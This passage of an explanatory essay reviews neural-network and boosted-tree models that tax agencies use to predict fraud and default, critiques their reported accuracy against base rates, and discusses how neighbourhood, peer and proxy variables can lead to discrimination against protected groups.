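Oliveira and Santos (2020), in *Estratégias para Combater a Sonegação Fiscal*, built a network for the sales tax of the Brazilian state of Bahia, where Oliveira is a tax auditor. It classified 71% of cases correctly and flagged 94% of the taxpayers whom officials had assessed for extra tax, but it also flagged 82% of those whom officials had not assessed. These percentages imply that about 70% of the cases had an assessment, so flagging everyone would have been about 70% accurate. The figures come from the training run, not from cases held back for testing. Oliveira and Santos regard the performance as good, but the network had learned very little about telling the two groups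 apart.

The Californian network looks worse but is probably more useful. Chan and colleagues worked with the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration to predict which audits would bring in enough money to justify their cost. They had records for 8,647 restaurant businesses, but filtering left only 210 audited businesses, with 2,614 tax records. The network has 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 19 and 8 units. Its precision was 40.1%, its recall 58.7% and its accuracy 61.2%.

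Only 23% of the records belonged to worthwhile audits, so a model that labeled every audit as not worthwhile would have been about 77% accurate without finding a single worthwhile one. The network's flags were right 40% of the time, compared with 23% for picking at random among audited restaurants. (A heading in the paper puts the share of correct leads at 65%, but that figure is the training accuracy.) The final check used only about 260 records, so the true precision could be quite different. Auditors had also chosen all 210 businesses, so nobody knows how the network would do on restaurants they had passed over, a problem known as selective labels.

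Payment default is easier to predict. Siimon used 12 months of tax debt data from 49,156 small and medium-sized Estonian firms to predict whether each would owe more than €100 at the end of the next month. The models scored only firms that had owed tax in at least two of the 12 months, and about half of these owed tax again the next month. The neural network predicted the outcome correctly for 84.2% of the scored firms.

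For all other firms, Siimon predicted no debt. Combined with the best model, this gave an accuracy of 95.3%, but predicting no debt for every firm would have been 92.4% accurate, because only 7.6% of test cases involved a debt. More impressively, the combined method caught 80% of the debts and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the cases without one. By the formula above, about 72% of its flags were correct. The debt labels also don't depend on who was chosen for an audit.

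Mexico's network instead reads a taxpayer's invoices in sequence and carries information forward from one to the next. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* tests it on 500 known issuers of fake invoices and 500 taxpayers about whom nothing was known. The network flagged 448 of the known issuers and 84 of the others. The paper counts those 84 as mistakes, although some may be evaders whom the authorities had missed.

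| Network | What it predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Fraud label on an income tax return | 84.2% | 62.6% |
| California | Audit worth its cost | 61.2% | About 77% |
| Bahia | Assessment for extra sales tax | 71% | About 70% |
| Estonia | Unpaid tax next month, firms with recent debts | 84.2% | 50.5% |
| Mexico | Issuing fake invoices | 86.4% | 50% |

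A network can be highly accurate because its task is easy. *Artificial Neural Networks for Predicting Taxpaying Behaviour of Indonesian Firms* (Rosid, 2023) reports average accuracy above 92% on 538,254 corporate tax records. The network sorts firms into three classes by the ratio of their income tax to their turnover, with the lowest class below 0.59%. Its inputs include profit margins and tax adjustments from the same returns. Since a firm's tax depends mostly on its profit, the network is largely relearning how to calculate the tax. It can't distinguish firms in the lowest class that hid their profit from those that made none. Rosid, who works for Indonesia's tax authority, suggests that the results could point to areas of possible misreporting, but the labels weren't based on audit findings.

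The newest design among these studies is the graph neural network, which scores a company using its own features and those of the people, companies and goods connected to it. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TED*, tested one on data from two Chinese tax bureaus. They report that its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 8.5% higher than the best earlier method's. On the first dataset, its accuracy was 94.7% when it was trained on equal numbers of evaders and other companies.

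This is a strong result, but the two test sets contained only 398 and 514 companies. People had labelled only about 5% of the companies in the data, and the rest may be harder to classify. For instance, the labelled companies could be the ones whose evasion was easy to notice.

### Neural networks and boosted trees

Pérez López and colleagues write that neural networks normally predict better than other models, but the only comparison they describe for their own data is with another kind of neural network. Chan and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They infer that networks outperform simpler methods if they have enough training data.

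The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, especially with 2,614 records. Large collections of decision trees can also approximate complicated patterns, so the theorem isn't a reason to prefer networks to trees.

Siimon's Estonian study offers the fairest comparison because it tested several methods on the same data. The best network got 84.2% of cases right, a single decision tree 84.4%, and a random forest, which averages many trees, 84.5%. The gap between the network and the forest is about 120 cases out of 52,723, so the choice of method made almost no difference. Most of the accuracy came from one feature, last month's unpaid tax, since a forest that used only that feature was right 80.4% of the time.

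Random forests are closely related to boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Few studies directly compare boosted trees with networks on tax data, though the trees performed better in the Lebanese study. *Improving Tax Audit Efficiency Using Machine Learning* (2022) also relies mainly on boosting to predict fraud among Armenian businesses.

Chan and colleagues used both methods. The approach they had used to select audits did poorly at predicting how much money an audit would bring in. They switched to boosted trees, trained on smaller groups of similar cases, and these explained about a third of the variation in the amount.

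The case for neural networks is stronger when the data don't fit into an ordinary table. A recurrent network can process all of a Mexican company's invoices, whether there are three or three thousand, while a tree model needs someone to summarise them first. A graph network can similarly use connections between companies directly. Xu and colleagues' graph network reached 94.7% accuracy on the first dataset, compared with 77.6% for a boosted-tree model. But the tree model used only each company's own features, so much of the advantage may come from the extra information. Boosted trees might close some of the gap if someone turned the connections into features.

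For an ordinary table of return items, these studies give an agency little reason to expect a neural network to beat boosted trees. Two methods that do equally well on average may also pick different people. In Mexico, the researchers ran both the network and a random forest on all active taxpayers, before narrowing the results to those with close links to known evaders. The network produced about 150,000 suspects and the forest about 128,000, but only 43,650 taxpayers were on both lists, so for most suspects, being flagged depended on which model the researchers used.

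### Why the reasons for a score are hard to read

In logistic regression, the weight for lateness shows whether filing late raises the risk score and by how much. Even a neural network as small as the café's has no single number that shows this. With costs at 70% of sales and the original weights, filing 8 days late gives the café a score of 29%. Filing 20 days late gives 46%, but filing 32 days late gives only 41%. Lateness raises the score through the first hidden unit and lowers it through the second. By 32 days, the first unit is close to its maximum of 1 and can add little more, while the second still lowers the score.

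In the Spanish network, each component affects the output through seven hidden units. According to the published weights, the ninth component, which covers deductible expenses and investment incentives, raises the fraud score through two of the units and lowers it through the other five. The size of each effect depends on the other ten components.

The size of the weights doesn't reliably show how much each component affects the score either. Pérez López and colleagues name the first, eighth and fourth components as having a greater effect on the prediction. But the two largest weights in the hidden layer belong to the seventh and ninth, and none of the eighth component's weights is above 0.9. With these weights, a return exactly average on all 11 components would get a fraud score above 99%, which nobody could guess from reading the weights. Perhaps hardly any real return looks like that,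 since most people have no farm income or investment incentives.

The components make the score even harder to explain, because a taxpayer who asks what was wrong with the return learns little from being told that component 9 was too high. It is also hard to identify a person from component values, which the researchers count as an advantage.

Researchers can partly determine which features a network relies on by changing its inputs. The Mexican team added random noise to one feature at a time and found that the amounts on a taxpayer's valid invoices affected the predictions most. Chan and colleagues, who call the inner workings of neural networks opaque, removed features one by one to see which the network needed. These included the tax due, the type of business and whether the owner filed quarterly or annually. Both methods show which features matter across all taxpayers, but those may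 not be the ones that mattered for a particular restaurant. Other tools estimate how much each feature contributed to a single score, and agencies can use them in testing, but the results are approximations.

Rosid, drawing on the manual for the software used in the Indonesian study, recommends a standard statistical model when the main aim is to understand how features relate to the outcome. Switching from a neural network to boosted trees wouldn't help much, because they are also hard to interpret.

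The user of the program that runs Bahia's network enters a taxpayer's profile. For a large retailer's head office with share capital and tax payments in certain ranges, the screen displays a risk of 0.85569 and the word "high". An official may have little else to go on, and still has to go through the retailer's books to find out what, if anything, is wrong.

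## Variables that describe a taxpayer's social surroundings

Social-environment variables describe the people and places around the taxpayer, whereas most of the features in the previous section came from the taxpayer's own returns, invoices or payment record. A model that uses social-environment variables can give different risk scores to two taxpayers whose own records are identical.

Two cafés might have the same sales, costs and filing dates, but nearly every business on the first café's street files on time, while many on the second café's street don't. A model that uses only their tax returns would give them the same default-risk score. If it also used their neighbourhoods, it would probably give the second café a higher score.

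### Four kinds of variable

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Place | Neighbourhood, municipality, average local income |
| Household and family | Marital status, number of children, relatives who own companies |
| Business contacts | Suppliers, customers, investors, tax preparer |
| Compliance of peers | Share of nearby businesses that file late, number of known evaders among trading partners |

These kinds of variables overlap. For example, the share of a tax preparer's other clients who underreported describes both a business contact and the compliance of peers. Variables that measure peers' compliance also depend on earlier findings about those peers, so a mistaken finding against one business can raise the scores of others.

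### Why surroundings might predict default

A taxpayer's neighbourhood can help a model predict default partly because local economies differ. In a town where most people work at the hospital, residents can hide little of their income. They can hide more in a town full of builders and market traders, whose customers often pay in cash. In this case, neighbourhood is a rough substitute for occupation, so it should add less to a model that already includes occupation.

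People also learn about tax from each other. Tax agencies keep their audit rules secret, so a shopkeeper who wonders how likely an audit is may ask other shopkeepers. *Predictive Analytics and the Targeting of Audits* (Hashimzade, Myles and Rablen, 2014) cites studies going back to 1976 that found more evasion among people who knew more evaders. This could be because people copy their friends or because evaders seek each other out.

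Tax preparers can spread both good and bad habits among their clients, and one who invents a deduction for one client can easily do it for many others. In the United States, 52.9% of income tax filers paid a human preparer in the 2018 fiscal year, according to an official figure cited by Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues (2025). *Tax Professionals*, a study of evasion among preparers' clients, found that a taxpayer's evasion correlates with that of the same professional's other customers. It gives evidence that this happens both because taxpayers who want to evade choose tolerant professionals and because professionals pass information between clients.

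A model can use the correlation whatever its cause, but the cause matters more for judging the client, who may have chosen a preparer known for suspiciously large refunds or may not know that anything is wrong.

### Experiments on neighbours, clients and trading partners

The best evidence that tax behaviour spreads comes from experiments in which an agency contacts some taxpayers at random and researchers track what the others do. In *Heard it through the Grapevine*, Boning, Guyton and colleagues studied 12,172 American firms that an IRS algorithm had flagged as at risk of falling behind on payroll and withheld income taxes. The IRS sent an officer to visit 4,209 of them, wrote to another 4,069 and did not contact the rest.

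Visited firms paid an average of $3,686 more in the following quarter. The firms in the experiment shared a tax preparer with 23 other firms on average, and four quarters after a visit, each of the preparer's other clients was paying an extra $243. Over the year, the extra tax from these other clients came to 1.2 times the extra tax from the visited firms. The letters had no measurable effect on other clients.

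The delay makes sense if preparers speak to most clients only occasionally. The total is less certain than the $243, however, because more than half of it comes from the estimates for the first three quarters ($86, $52 and $156), none of which clearly differs from zero.

For the IRS, $243 from each of 23 firms is a lot of money for one visit, but $243 is only about 1% of what the average American employer pays in these taxes each quarter. A peer effect can therefore matter a great deal to an agency's revenue but help little in predicting what one firm will do.

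An Austrian experiment had a similar result. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2020) studied letters sent to households that might be evading the television licence fee. Households that got no letter were more likely to start paying if their neighbours got one, and the effect was concentrated among close neighbours. According to Hertie School's *Contagious compliance*, the data covered more than 500,000 rural households. This indirect effect was small for each household, but its total was close to the letters' direct effect.

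Neighbours don't always have this influence. Boning and colleagues cite a 2018 Detroit study, which found no evidence that letters to people who had not filed city income tax returns led their neighbours to file. People in rural Austria may talk to their neighbours more than people in Detroit do, but the studies also differ in other ways.

The effect of a tax letter can spread between businesses that trade with each other. In Uganda, Almunia, Henning and colleagues (*Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, 2025) tested letters about sales that the seller and buyer had reported differently for VAT. After the letters, firms corrected 23.8% of the discrepancies, fourteen times the rate without letters. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyer had received a letter, so the buyers had presumably told them. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that the effect extended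 to transactions with other trading partners.

These experiments show that news of enforcement spreads between taxpayers, but not that your neighbour's default predicts yours or that adding neighbours' defaults to a model would make it more accurate.

### Simulating how attitudes spread

Hashimzade and colleagues built a computer simulation of this process. Each year, its taxpayers choose between a job and two kinds of self-employment, one riskier than the other. Only the self-employed can evade tax. They decide how much income to declare based partly on how likely they think an audit is and how much they value honesty.

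Both of these change with experience. An audit raises a taxpayer's belief about the chance of another audit to a fixed level *P*. Each year without one multiplies the belief by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Taxpayers who are linked in a network also sometimes meet and share what they know, and each moves towards the other's belief. The meetings affect the weight χ that a taxpayer puts on honesty too:

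χ<sub>new</sub> = (*M*χ + *h*) / (*M* + 1)

Here *M* is the number of earlier meetings at which the taxpayer exchanged information, and *h* is 1 if the other person complied and 0 if they evaded. A taxpayer with a weight of 0.5 after four such meetings moves to 0.6 after meeting an honest taxpayer, or to 0.4 after meeting an evader. After 99 meetings, one more hardly changes the weight.

The simulated agency audited 5% of the self-employed at random each year, but the self-employed came to believe that their chance of an audit was between 17% and 19%. This can happen because people forget an audit slowly. If an audit raises a person's belief to 100% and each year without one cuts it by a quarter, the average belief settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.75), or about 17%.

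People in the different occupations also developed different compliance habits. Compliance was about 89% to 90% in the safer kind of self-employment and 82% to 83% in the riskier kind, which attracted the people most willing to take risks.

The agency then began to choose audits with a statistical model that used declared income, occupation and whether the taxpayer had just been audited, and revenue rose. In one run, the agency chose half of its audits at random and aimed the other half at the people most likely to evade. At first it concentrated on the riskier occupation, and compliance rose there but fell in the other occupation. Later the model shifted audits to the other occupation, and the pattern reversed. Features that describe a group can therefore go out of date because the agency acts on them.

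A related simulation, *Risk-Based Audits in a Behavioural Model* (2015), adds ageing. Taxpayers generally become more cautious as they get older, and new ones replace them when they retire. The agency audits 10% of the self-employed. Audits selected by a model brought in more in their worst year than random audits did in their best. The model could use the taxpayer's age, occupation and last audit as well as declared income, but in practice it came close to a simple income rule. It selected almost everyone in the lowest three percentiles of declared income and few people much higher up.

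Both simulations assume that attitudes spread through contact. They show how groups could come to differ if this happens, but they aren't evidence that it does. The agency doesn't know who talks to whom in either simulation, so neither one tests whether that information would improve the agency's scores.

### Neighbourhood as an input in Valle del Cauca

A pilot in the Colombian department of Valle del Cauca used neighbourhood as a variable to find businesses that had failed to file for three regional taxes. *Algoritmos para la fiscalización inteligente en el Valle del Cauca* (Castro, Plaza and Torres, 2022) describes the pilot, which covered a tax on slaughtering cattle, a tax on lotteries from outside the department, and a contribution for sport and recreation.

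The data came from seven chambers of commerce and covered 4,525 companies. To protect the companies, the team encrypted their tax numbers and deleted their addresses, phone numbers and legal representatives, but kept their neighbourhoods. The 79 inputs included each company's neighbourhood, municipality, size, age, income and sector. A program then transformed these inputs into almost 200 features. Such a program might, for example, compare a company's income with the average for its neighbourhood.

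The model was built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, so it was not a neural network. It scored companies rather than individuals, although a small guesthouse and its owner may well be in the same neighbourhood.

The model classified companies as having not filed, filed correctly or filed incorrectly. Non-filers far outnumbered the others, so the team rebalanced the groups. It split the data 80/10/10 for training and checking, and measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precise the flags remain as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. The model scored between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

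These scores could be very good or barely better than guessing, depending on how the team balanced the test cases and which group it was measuring, and the paper gives neither detail. A model that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of cases it is looking for, so if nine in ten companies were non-filers, guessing would score 0.90. The share may have been even higher. In a separate part of the project, the team found about 70 cattle slaughter businesses in the national tax agency's data, and only one of them matched the department's own tax records.

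That comparison also suggests an easier way to find non-filers: the department can look for businesses that are on the national list but not on its own, without using any information about their neighbourhoods. Someone still has to check that each business owes the tax. Of the 1,175 companies in the model's results, 559 were classified under lotteries, where the authors report a lot of spurious information because the business code also covers other gambling.

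Castro and colleagues write that they do not need to explain why particular combinations of features work, and leave that to forensic accounting and econometrics. This is reasonable if the department only wants a list of companies to look up, since an official can quickly see whether a company has filed. But without an explanation, nobody knows whether the model relies on neighbourhood, or whether it simply gives higher scores to companies in poor areas. Castro and colleagues also call for legal safeguards and impartiality, which would be hard to check without that information.

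### A profile of Spanish "potential fraud"

Researchers can also score taxpayers first and look at their social surroundings afterwards. González Vasco, Delgado Rodríguez and de Lucas Santos did this with about 2.16 million Spanish returns for 2013 in *Segmentation of Potential Fraud Taxpayers and Characterization in Personal Income Tax* (2021). Two of the three also worked on the Spanish network described in the previous section.

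The study had no records of actual fraud, so it used an artificial label, "potential fraud", for taxpayers whose tax credits were higher than those of 95% of people in the same income group. The label covered 34,586 returns, or 1.6% of the sample. A multilayer perceptron with seven hidden units was trained to predict the label, and a decision tree then divided the taxpayers into segments by their scores. In the three riskiest segments, between 80% and 87% of people had the label, compared with less than 0.2% in the two safest.

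The riskiest segments had more men, more married people, more people aged 40 to 55 and more residents of Madrid and Barcelona. Most people in these segments had incomes above €54,000, and over 70% claimed between €600 and €800 in tax relief for buying their main home. People in the two safest segments claimed none.

The tax relief probably explains much of the profile. It is one of the credits the researchers used to make the label, and married people in their forties with good incomes are likely to have a mortgage. The profile therefore describes people who claim large tax credits, whether or not they are entitled to them. González Vasco and colleagues acknowledge that some of the items their network relied on offer no real opportunity for fraud, because the tax authority can easily check them against other records.

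The paper also cites research published in 2017 that found the lowest compliance in Madrid and Barcelona and among high earners. This gives some independent support for the parts of the profile about place and income, but not for those about sex or marriage. The paper nevertheless recommends such profiles for selecting returns to audit. An agency that followed this advice would be checking people partly because they were married, based on a label that didn't come from any audit.

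### Distance from known evaders

The Mexican study of fake invoices looked more directly at whom each taxpayer traded with. *Identifying tax evasion in Mexico with tools from network science* treats taxpayers as points in a network and invoices as links between them. A firm that invoices a known evader is one step away, and a firm that invoices that firm is two steps away. The researchers counted the known evaders fewer than three steps from each suspect during a year, then divided by the number of months in which any were that close. They divided each result by the year's highest to get a proximity index between 0 and 1.

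Some taxpayers were close to more than 100 known evaders in a single month, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the index ignores months in which a taxpayer was close to no evaders. A firm that was close to 12 evaders in only one month therefore scores at least as high as a firm that was close to the same 12 all year, even though being close to them for one month seems more likely to be innocent.

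The researchers used the index only after their neural network and random forest had produced a list of suspects. Their lower estimate of evasion included only the quarter of suspects with the highest index, or 7,677 taxpayers. Adding each taxpayer's position in the invoice network to the neural network's inputs did not make it more accurate. The researchers warn that honest citizens and companies may look like evaders because their data show similar patterns, and conclude that people must make the final decision.

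Chinese researchers have used ownership and family ties as well as trade links. *TaxThemis* (Lin, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for finding groups of companies that move profits between them to pay less tax. The researchers had records of more than 4 million taxpayers and 14 million VAT invoices from Shaanxi province. Two companies count as related if, for example, they have a common owner or their owners are relatives. Trade between related companies is legal if they pay the tax due, so the relationship alone does not prove wrongdoing. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier programs that searched for suspicious patterns of relationships flagged many innocent groups. Their system also shows officers the transactions and each company's profits.

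### Judging people by their surroundings

The main objection to these variables is that tax authorities who use them judge people by what others do. A café owner who filed on time can still get a higher risk score because the neighbours didn't.

Defenders can reply that officials use a flag only to decide where to look and still have to examine the café's own return. *Risk-Based Audits in a Behavioural Model* notes that revenue services mostly treat predictions as a guide and leave an important role for the auditor's judgement. Defenders could also point out that every risk score draws on other people's behaviour. For example, filing late counts against a café only because other late filers turned out to have underreported.

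Although this last point is true, the owner can file on time next year but can't do much about the neighbourhood. The reply is also weaker when a flag leads to a frozen refund than when it leads to a text message. A clean audit doesn't change the neighbourhood, so the same owner may be checked again a year later.

A taxpayer's choice of tax preparer is easier to defend as a variable, because a client can switch to another one. A client who chose a preparer for improbably large refunds has little reason to object to being flagged. But many clients can't tell a good preparer from a bad one, often because they lack the tax knowledge they are paying for. The agency could also investigate the preparer before it flags all the clients.

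Trading partners are a harder case because a firm can drop a suspicious supplier but can't undo last year's invoices. It may also never have heard of an evader that trades with one of its partners.

Taxpayers don't choose their relatives, but an auditor has good reason to want to know when two companies that trade with each other at unusual prices are owned by brothers. The relationship helps explain something the taxpayers themselves did. One brother's late filing is a much weaker reason to check the other.

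Whether people can change a variable is therefore not a sufficient test of whether it is fair to use. A variable that is easy to change can also be less useful to the agency, because dishonest taxpayers can change it too. An evader can find a new tax preparer in an afternoon, while moving to another neighbourhood is expensive, so an agency that cares only about accuracy may prefer variables that people can't easily change.

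A better test is whether the variable helps officials understand the taxpayer's own transactions. An invoice from a known evader does, but a neighbourhood usually doesn't, and it can also reveal a person's likely ethnic origin. An agency that wants to use neighbourhood should at least show that including it makes the scores more accurate. The Valle del Cauca team did not report whether it did. The Mexican researchers added the taxpayer's state, a much larger area than a neighbourhood, and their network did no better.

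## How neutral variables stand in for protected characteristics

A tax model can treat ethnic groups differently even if its data doesn't include ethnic origin, because variables such as postcodes can act as proxies for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that researchers call this redundant encoding, since other columns repeat some of the information the missing one would have contained. The IRS, for example, doesn't collect information about race, but a taxpayer's neighbourhood, name and family provide some of that information.

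If one group, such as a minority, is labelled as defaulting more often than others, any feature that helps tell the groups apart will reduce the model's error in training. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce such a difference, whether or not the protected characteristic is among its inputs. The difference in the labels may come from past audits rather than from taxpayers' behaviour.

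In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of a trait that helps predict the outcome and no permitted data capture the same thing more directly. They argue that if the obvious proxies are banned, the model will use less obvious ones. Their argument is based on how training works rather than on measurements of real systems. It applies only if group membership still helps predict default once the model has the other features. Otherwise, reconstructing group membership would not improve the model's predictions.

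### The probability of membership

A feature is a proxy if knowing it changes the probability that somebody belongs to the group. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 taxpayers who live in two areas:

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Others | 1,500 | 6,500 | 8,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The chance that a taxpayer belongs to the minority is 20% if their address is unknown, 50% if they live in North, and about 7% if they live in South.

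Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, measures the strength of a proxy with the Bayes factor, *B*. Sharma works for the American lender Upstart, and lenders have to look for proxies too. The formula uses odds, which are the probability of belonging to the group divided by the probability of not belonging:

odds after seeing the feature = *B* × odds before

*B* = P(feature | member) / P(feature | non-member)

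In the example, 75% of the minority and 18.75% of the others live in North, so *B* is 4. Before we know where a person lives, the odds that they belong to the minority are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. If they live in North, we multiply by 4 to get odds of 1, a probability of 50%.

If the agency flagged everyone in North, it would flag 75% of the minority and 18.75% of the others. A minority taxpayer would be four times as likely to be flagged, and this ratio is the Bayes factor. Living in North is a poor guide to whether a particular person belongs to the minority, since half the residents don't, but flagging everyone there would still produce a large difference between the groups.

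When a group is small, even a strong proxy leaves the probability of membership low. Sharma considers a rule that counts a feature as a proxy only if it raises that probability to 95%. This requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. The rule would miss most proxies for small minorities, so Sharma requires the same Bayes factor for every group.

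A feature can also be a proxy even if, on average, it reveals little about who belongs to a group. For example, a few members of one group might tick a box on the tax return that nobody else ticks. The box reveals little overall because most members leave it empty, but anyone who ticks it is certainly a member, and a model can treat those people differently. Sharma therefore looks for the value of a feature that reveals the most about group membership.

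### How weak proxies add up

Several features that each weakly predict a protected characteristic can predict it strongly in combination. Suppose five features of a taxpayer each have a Bayes factor of 2 in favor of belonging to a minority. If the probability of belonging to that minority starts at 20%, it rises to 33% after the first feature, then to 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%.

This multiplication is correct only if the facts are independent within each group. A postcode and the distance to the nearest tax office give almost the same information, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence.

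A neural network can do this calculation in a single hidden unit. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds after = log odds before + log *B*<sub>1</sub> + log *B*<sub>2</sub> + …

A hidden unit also adds up weighted features and passes the total through a curve. If the features are yes-or-no facts and the weights are right, a tanh unit gives exactly 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of membership. So one of the two hidden units in the café's network could, in principle, have represented ethnic origin. Nobody would have labelled it that way, and training would have moved the weights in that direction only if this improved the prediction of default.

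Some features predict a protected characteristic well only when a model combines them. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that once admitted only boys and later began to admit girls. Having gone there may be a weak sign of sex, because many graduates are now women, but every former pupil over a certain age is a man. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language somebody speaks at home, which is a much better sign of being an immigrant if you also know which country they live in.

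A logistic regression gives each feature its own weight, so it can't represent most combinations like these unless a programmer adds them as new features. A neural network's hidden layers can form such combinations during training. Tschantz notes that more powerful methods are generally better at finding proxies, with exceptions. A simple model may use a crude proxy that a more powerful model would drop because it can build a better proxy.

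*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes how a company might disadvantage an ethnic group by accident. In its example, an electricity company finds a group of customers, defined by neighbourhood, car and birth date, of whom 5% disappear owing an average of €1,000. Their neighbours with other cars or birth dates never left a bad debt. The company only wants to avoid losses, but if most people who fit the description share an ethnic origin, it will treat that ethnic group worse.

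### Two towns with nearly the same flags

The numbers of people in North and South don't show why an agency would want to flag North. Here are two possible patterns of default:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Minority in North | 12% | 12% |
| Others in North | 12% | 6% |
| Minority in South | 6% | 12% |
| Others in South | 6% | 6% |
| Everyone in North | 12% | 9% |
| Everyone in South | 6% | 6.4% |

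In the first town, default depends only on the area, perhaps because North has more market traders who take cash. In the second, it depends only on the group, so area doesn't improve the prediction once you know who belongs to the minority. A model without the group column would still rank North first for default risk in both towns.

Suppose the agency flags everyone in North. In the first town, it flags 73.7% of compliant minority taxpayers (1,320 of 1,790) and 17.8% of other compliant taxpayers (1,320 of 7,430). In the second, the figures are 75.0% and 18.8%. These false positive rates are too similar to distinguish the two towns.

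In both towns, a neutral rule hits one group much harder, which American lawyers call disparate impact. Only the second town has proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's narrow sense, which requires that a practice be useful at least partly because it affects the protected group differently. In that town, flagging North works only because more of the minority live there.

The second town's rule also finds fewer defaulters than a rule based on the group column itself would. It flags 1,500 people in North who don't belong to the minority and are no more likely to default than similar people in South, and it misses the 500 minority taxpayers in South, whose risk is twice their neighbours'. The law is usually meant to prevent the agency from using the group column directly.

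Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the distinction with a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for gene variants that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic risk. The insurer probably isn't using it as a proxy for race, although most of the people who pay more may well be Black.

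### Neighbourhood and segregation

The best evidence that tax records can reveal race comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of about 148 million American tax returns, none of which recorded the taxpayer's race. The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and census block group, a small area used for population statistics. They matched some of the taxpayers to records in which people had stated their own race, to check the assumptions behind their use of these estimates.

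The estimates are far from perfect, and Elzayn and colleagues report ranges rather than single figures for differences between the races. But a model can treat groups differently without classifying each person correctly, as North shows. The study doesn't show that the IRS uses these details to select audits. The federal government says that it considers neither race nor where the taxpayer lives when selecting them.

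How much an address reveals about ethnic origin depends on how segregated the area is and how precise the address is. If nearly every district has the same mix of people, knowing the district reveals almost nothing, even if individual streets differ. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected trait is strong across the United States, absent in the state of Georgia and strong again in its capital, Atlanta. An agency therefore has to measure a proxy's strength among the taxpayers it scores, because a proxy that is weak on average nationally could be strong in one city.

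Neighbourhood also has the clearest history of deliberate use as a proxy. After laws banned racial discrimination in lending and insurance, many American firms refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz cite research on home insurance which found that the excluded areas did not match the real risks. So a firm's use of a proxy doesn't show that the proxy predicts anything.

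### Filing and payment history

Late filing can stand in for a protected characteristic, even though it seems a much fairer feature than a neighbourhood because it records something the taxpayer did. Some people file late because they can't read the letters, are waiting for documents from three employers, or were in hospital when the return was due. The first reason can make late filing a proxy for national origin, and the third can make it a proxy for disability.

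Suppose 10% of taxpayers have a disability, and 20% of them file late, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 taxpayers, 110 file late, and only 20 of those have a disability. An agency that flags late filers will flag disabled people at twice the rate of other taxpayers, even though late filing is a poor way to identify who has a disability.

These numbers are invented, because measurements of how filing history relates to language or disability are hard to find. On a related question, Elzayn and colleagues note that lower-income American households may have more trouble understanding an audit letter, finding the documents or getting expert help. If the IRS receives no reply by the deadline, it generally rejects the item the taxpayer claimed. The taxpayer's history then contains a correction, whether the claim was false or the letter was just confusing.

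*A Machine Learning Approach to Credit Allocation* (Vamossy, 2020) found that court judgments over unpaid private debts differ between white and Black neighbourhoods in the United States. A tax model that used such judgments as a feature might therefore pick up information about race. But the study compares neighbourhoods, so it doesn't show how much a judgment reveals about one person, and people may treat tax bills differently from credit card bills.

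### Spending, religion and health

Spending records can indicate protected characteristics. A deduction for a gift to a mosque or synagogue practically reveals the donor's religion, and one for dialysis costs does the same for illness. Regular transfers to relatives in Ghana suggest where someone's family comes from. Most taxpayers have no such entries, so their average association with protected characteristics is weak, but when the entries do appear, they identify a person's group almost perfectly.

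Prince and Schwarcz expect that a model without genetic test results would instead use data such as spending, television viewing and location. In one of their examples, visits to a support group's website suggest that someone may have the gene for Huntington's disease, which almost always causes the illness. The examples are illustrations rather than findings about a working model.

Health strongly affects what a life insurer pays out, so inferring it can improve the insurer's predictions. Religion has a less obvious link to underreporting, so inferring it would probably help a tax model less. The model could still learn to use religious gifts for another reason, for example if people often overstate them. The gift would then be legitimate evidence about the deduction, but the tax authority would still check religious people more often.

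The level of detail in spending data can matter more than the type of spending. An agency that has only the total of someone's donations has much less information about their religion than one that has the name of every recipient.

### Family structure and names

Weerts and colleagues measured how closely family structure is related to other variables in a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census, which researchers often use to test models. They used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their scale runs from 0, for unrelated variables, to 1, for interchangeable ones.

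| Feature | Information about sex | Information about race |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to the householder | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| Marital status | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| Occupation | 0.099 | 0.012 |
| Native country | 0.002 | 0.094 |

None of these numbers is near 1, even though virtually everyone listed as a husband was male and virtually everyone listed as a wife was female. The score for relationship is low partly because other entries, such as "unmarried", apply to both sexes. Similarly, everyone born in Laos was in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, but there were only 23 of them, so the pattern could be partly luck.

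Marital status can also stand in for sexual orientation. In a country where same-sex couples can't marry, people who only have same-sex relationships will all be recorded as never married. Many straight people have never married either, so the record doesn't identify anyone's orientation, but a rule that counted against unmarried people would still disadvantage everyone who only has same-sex relationships.

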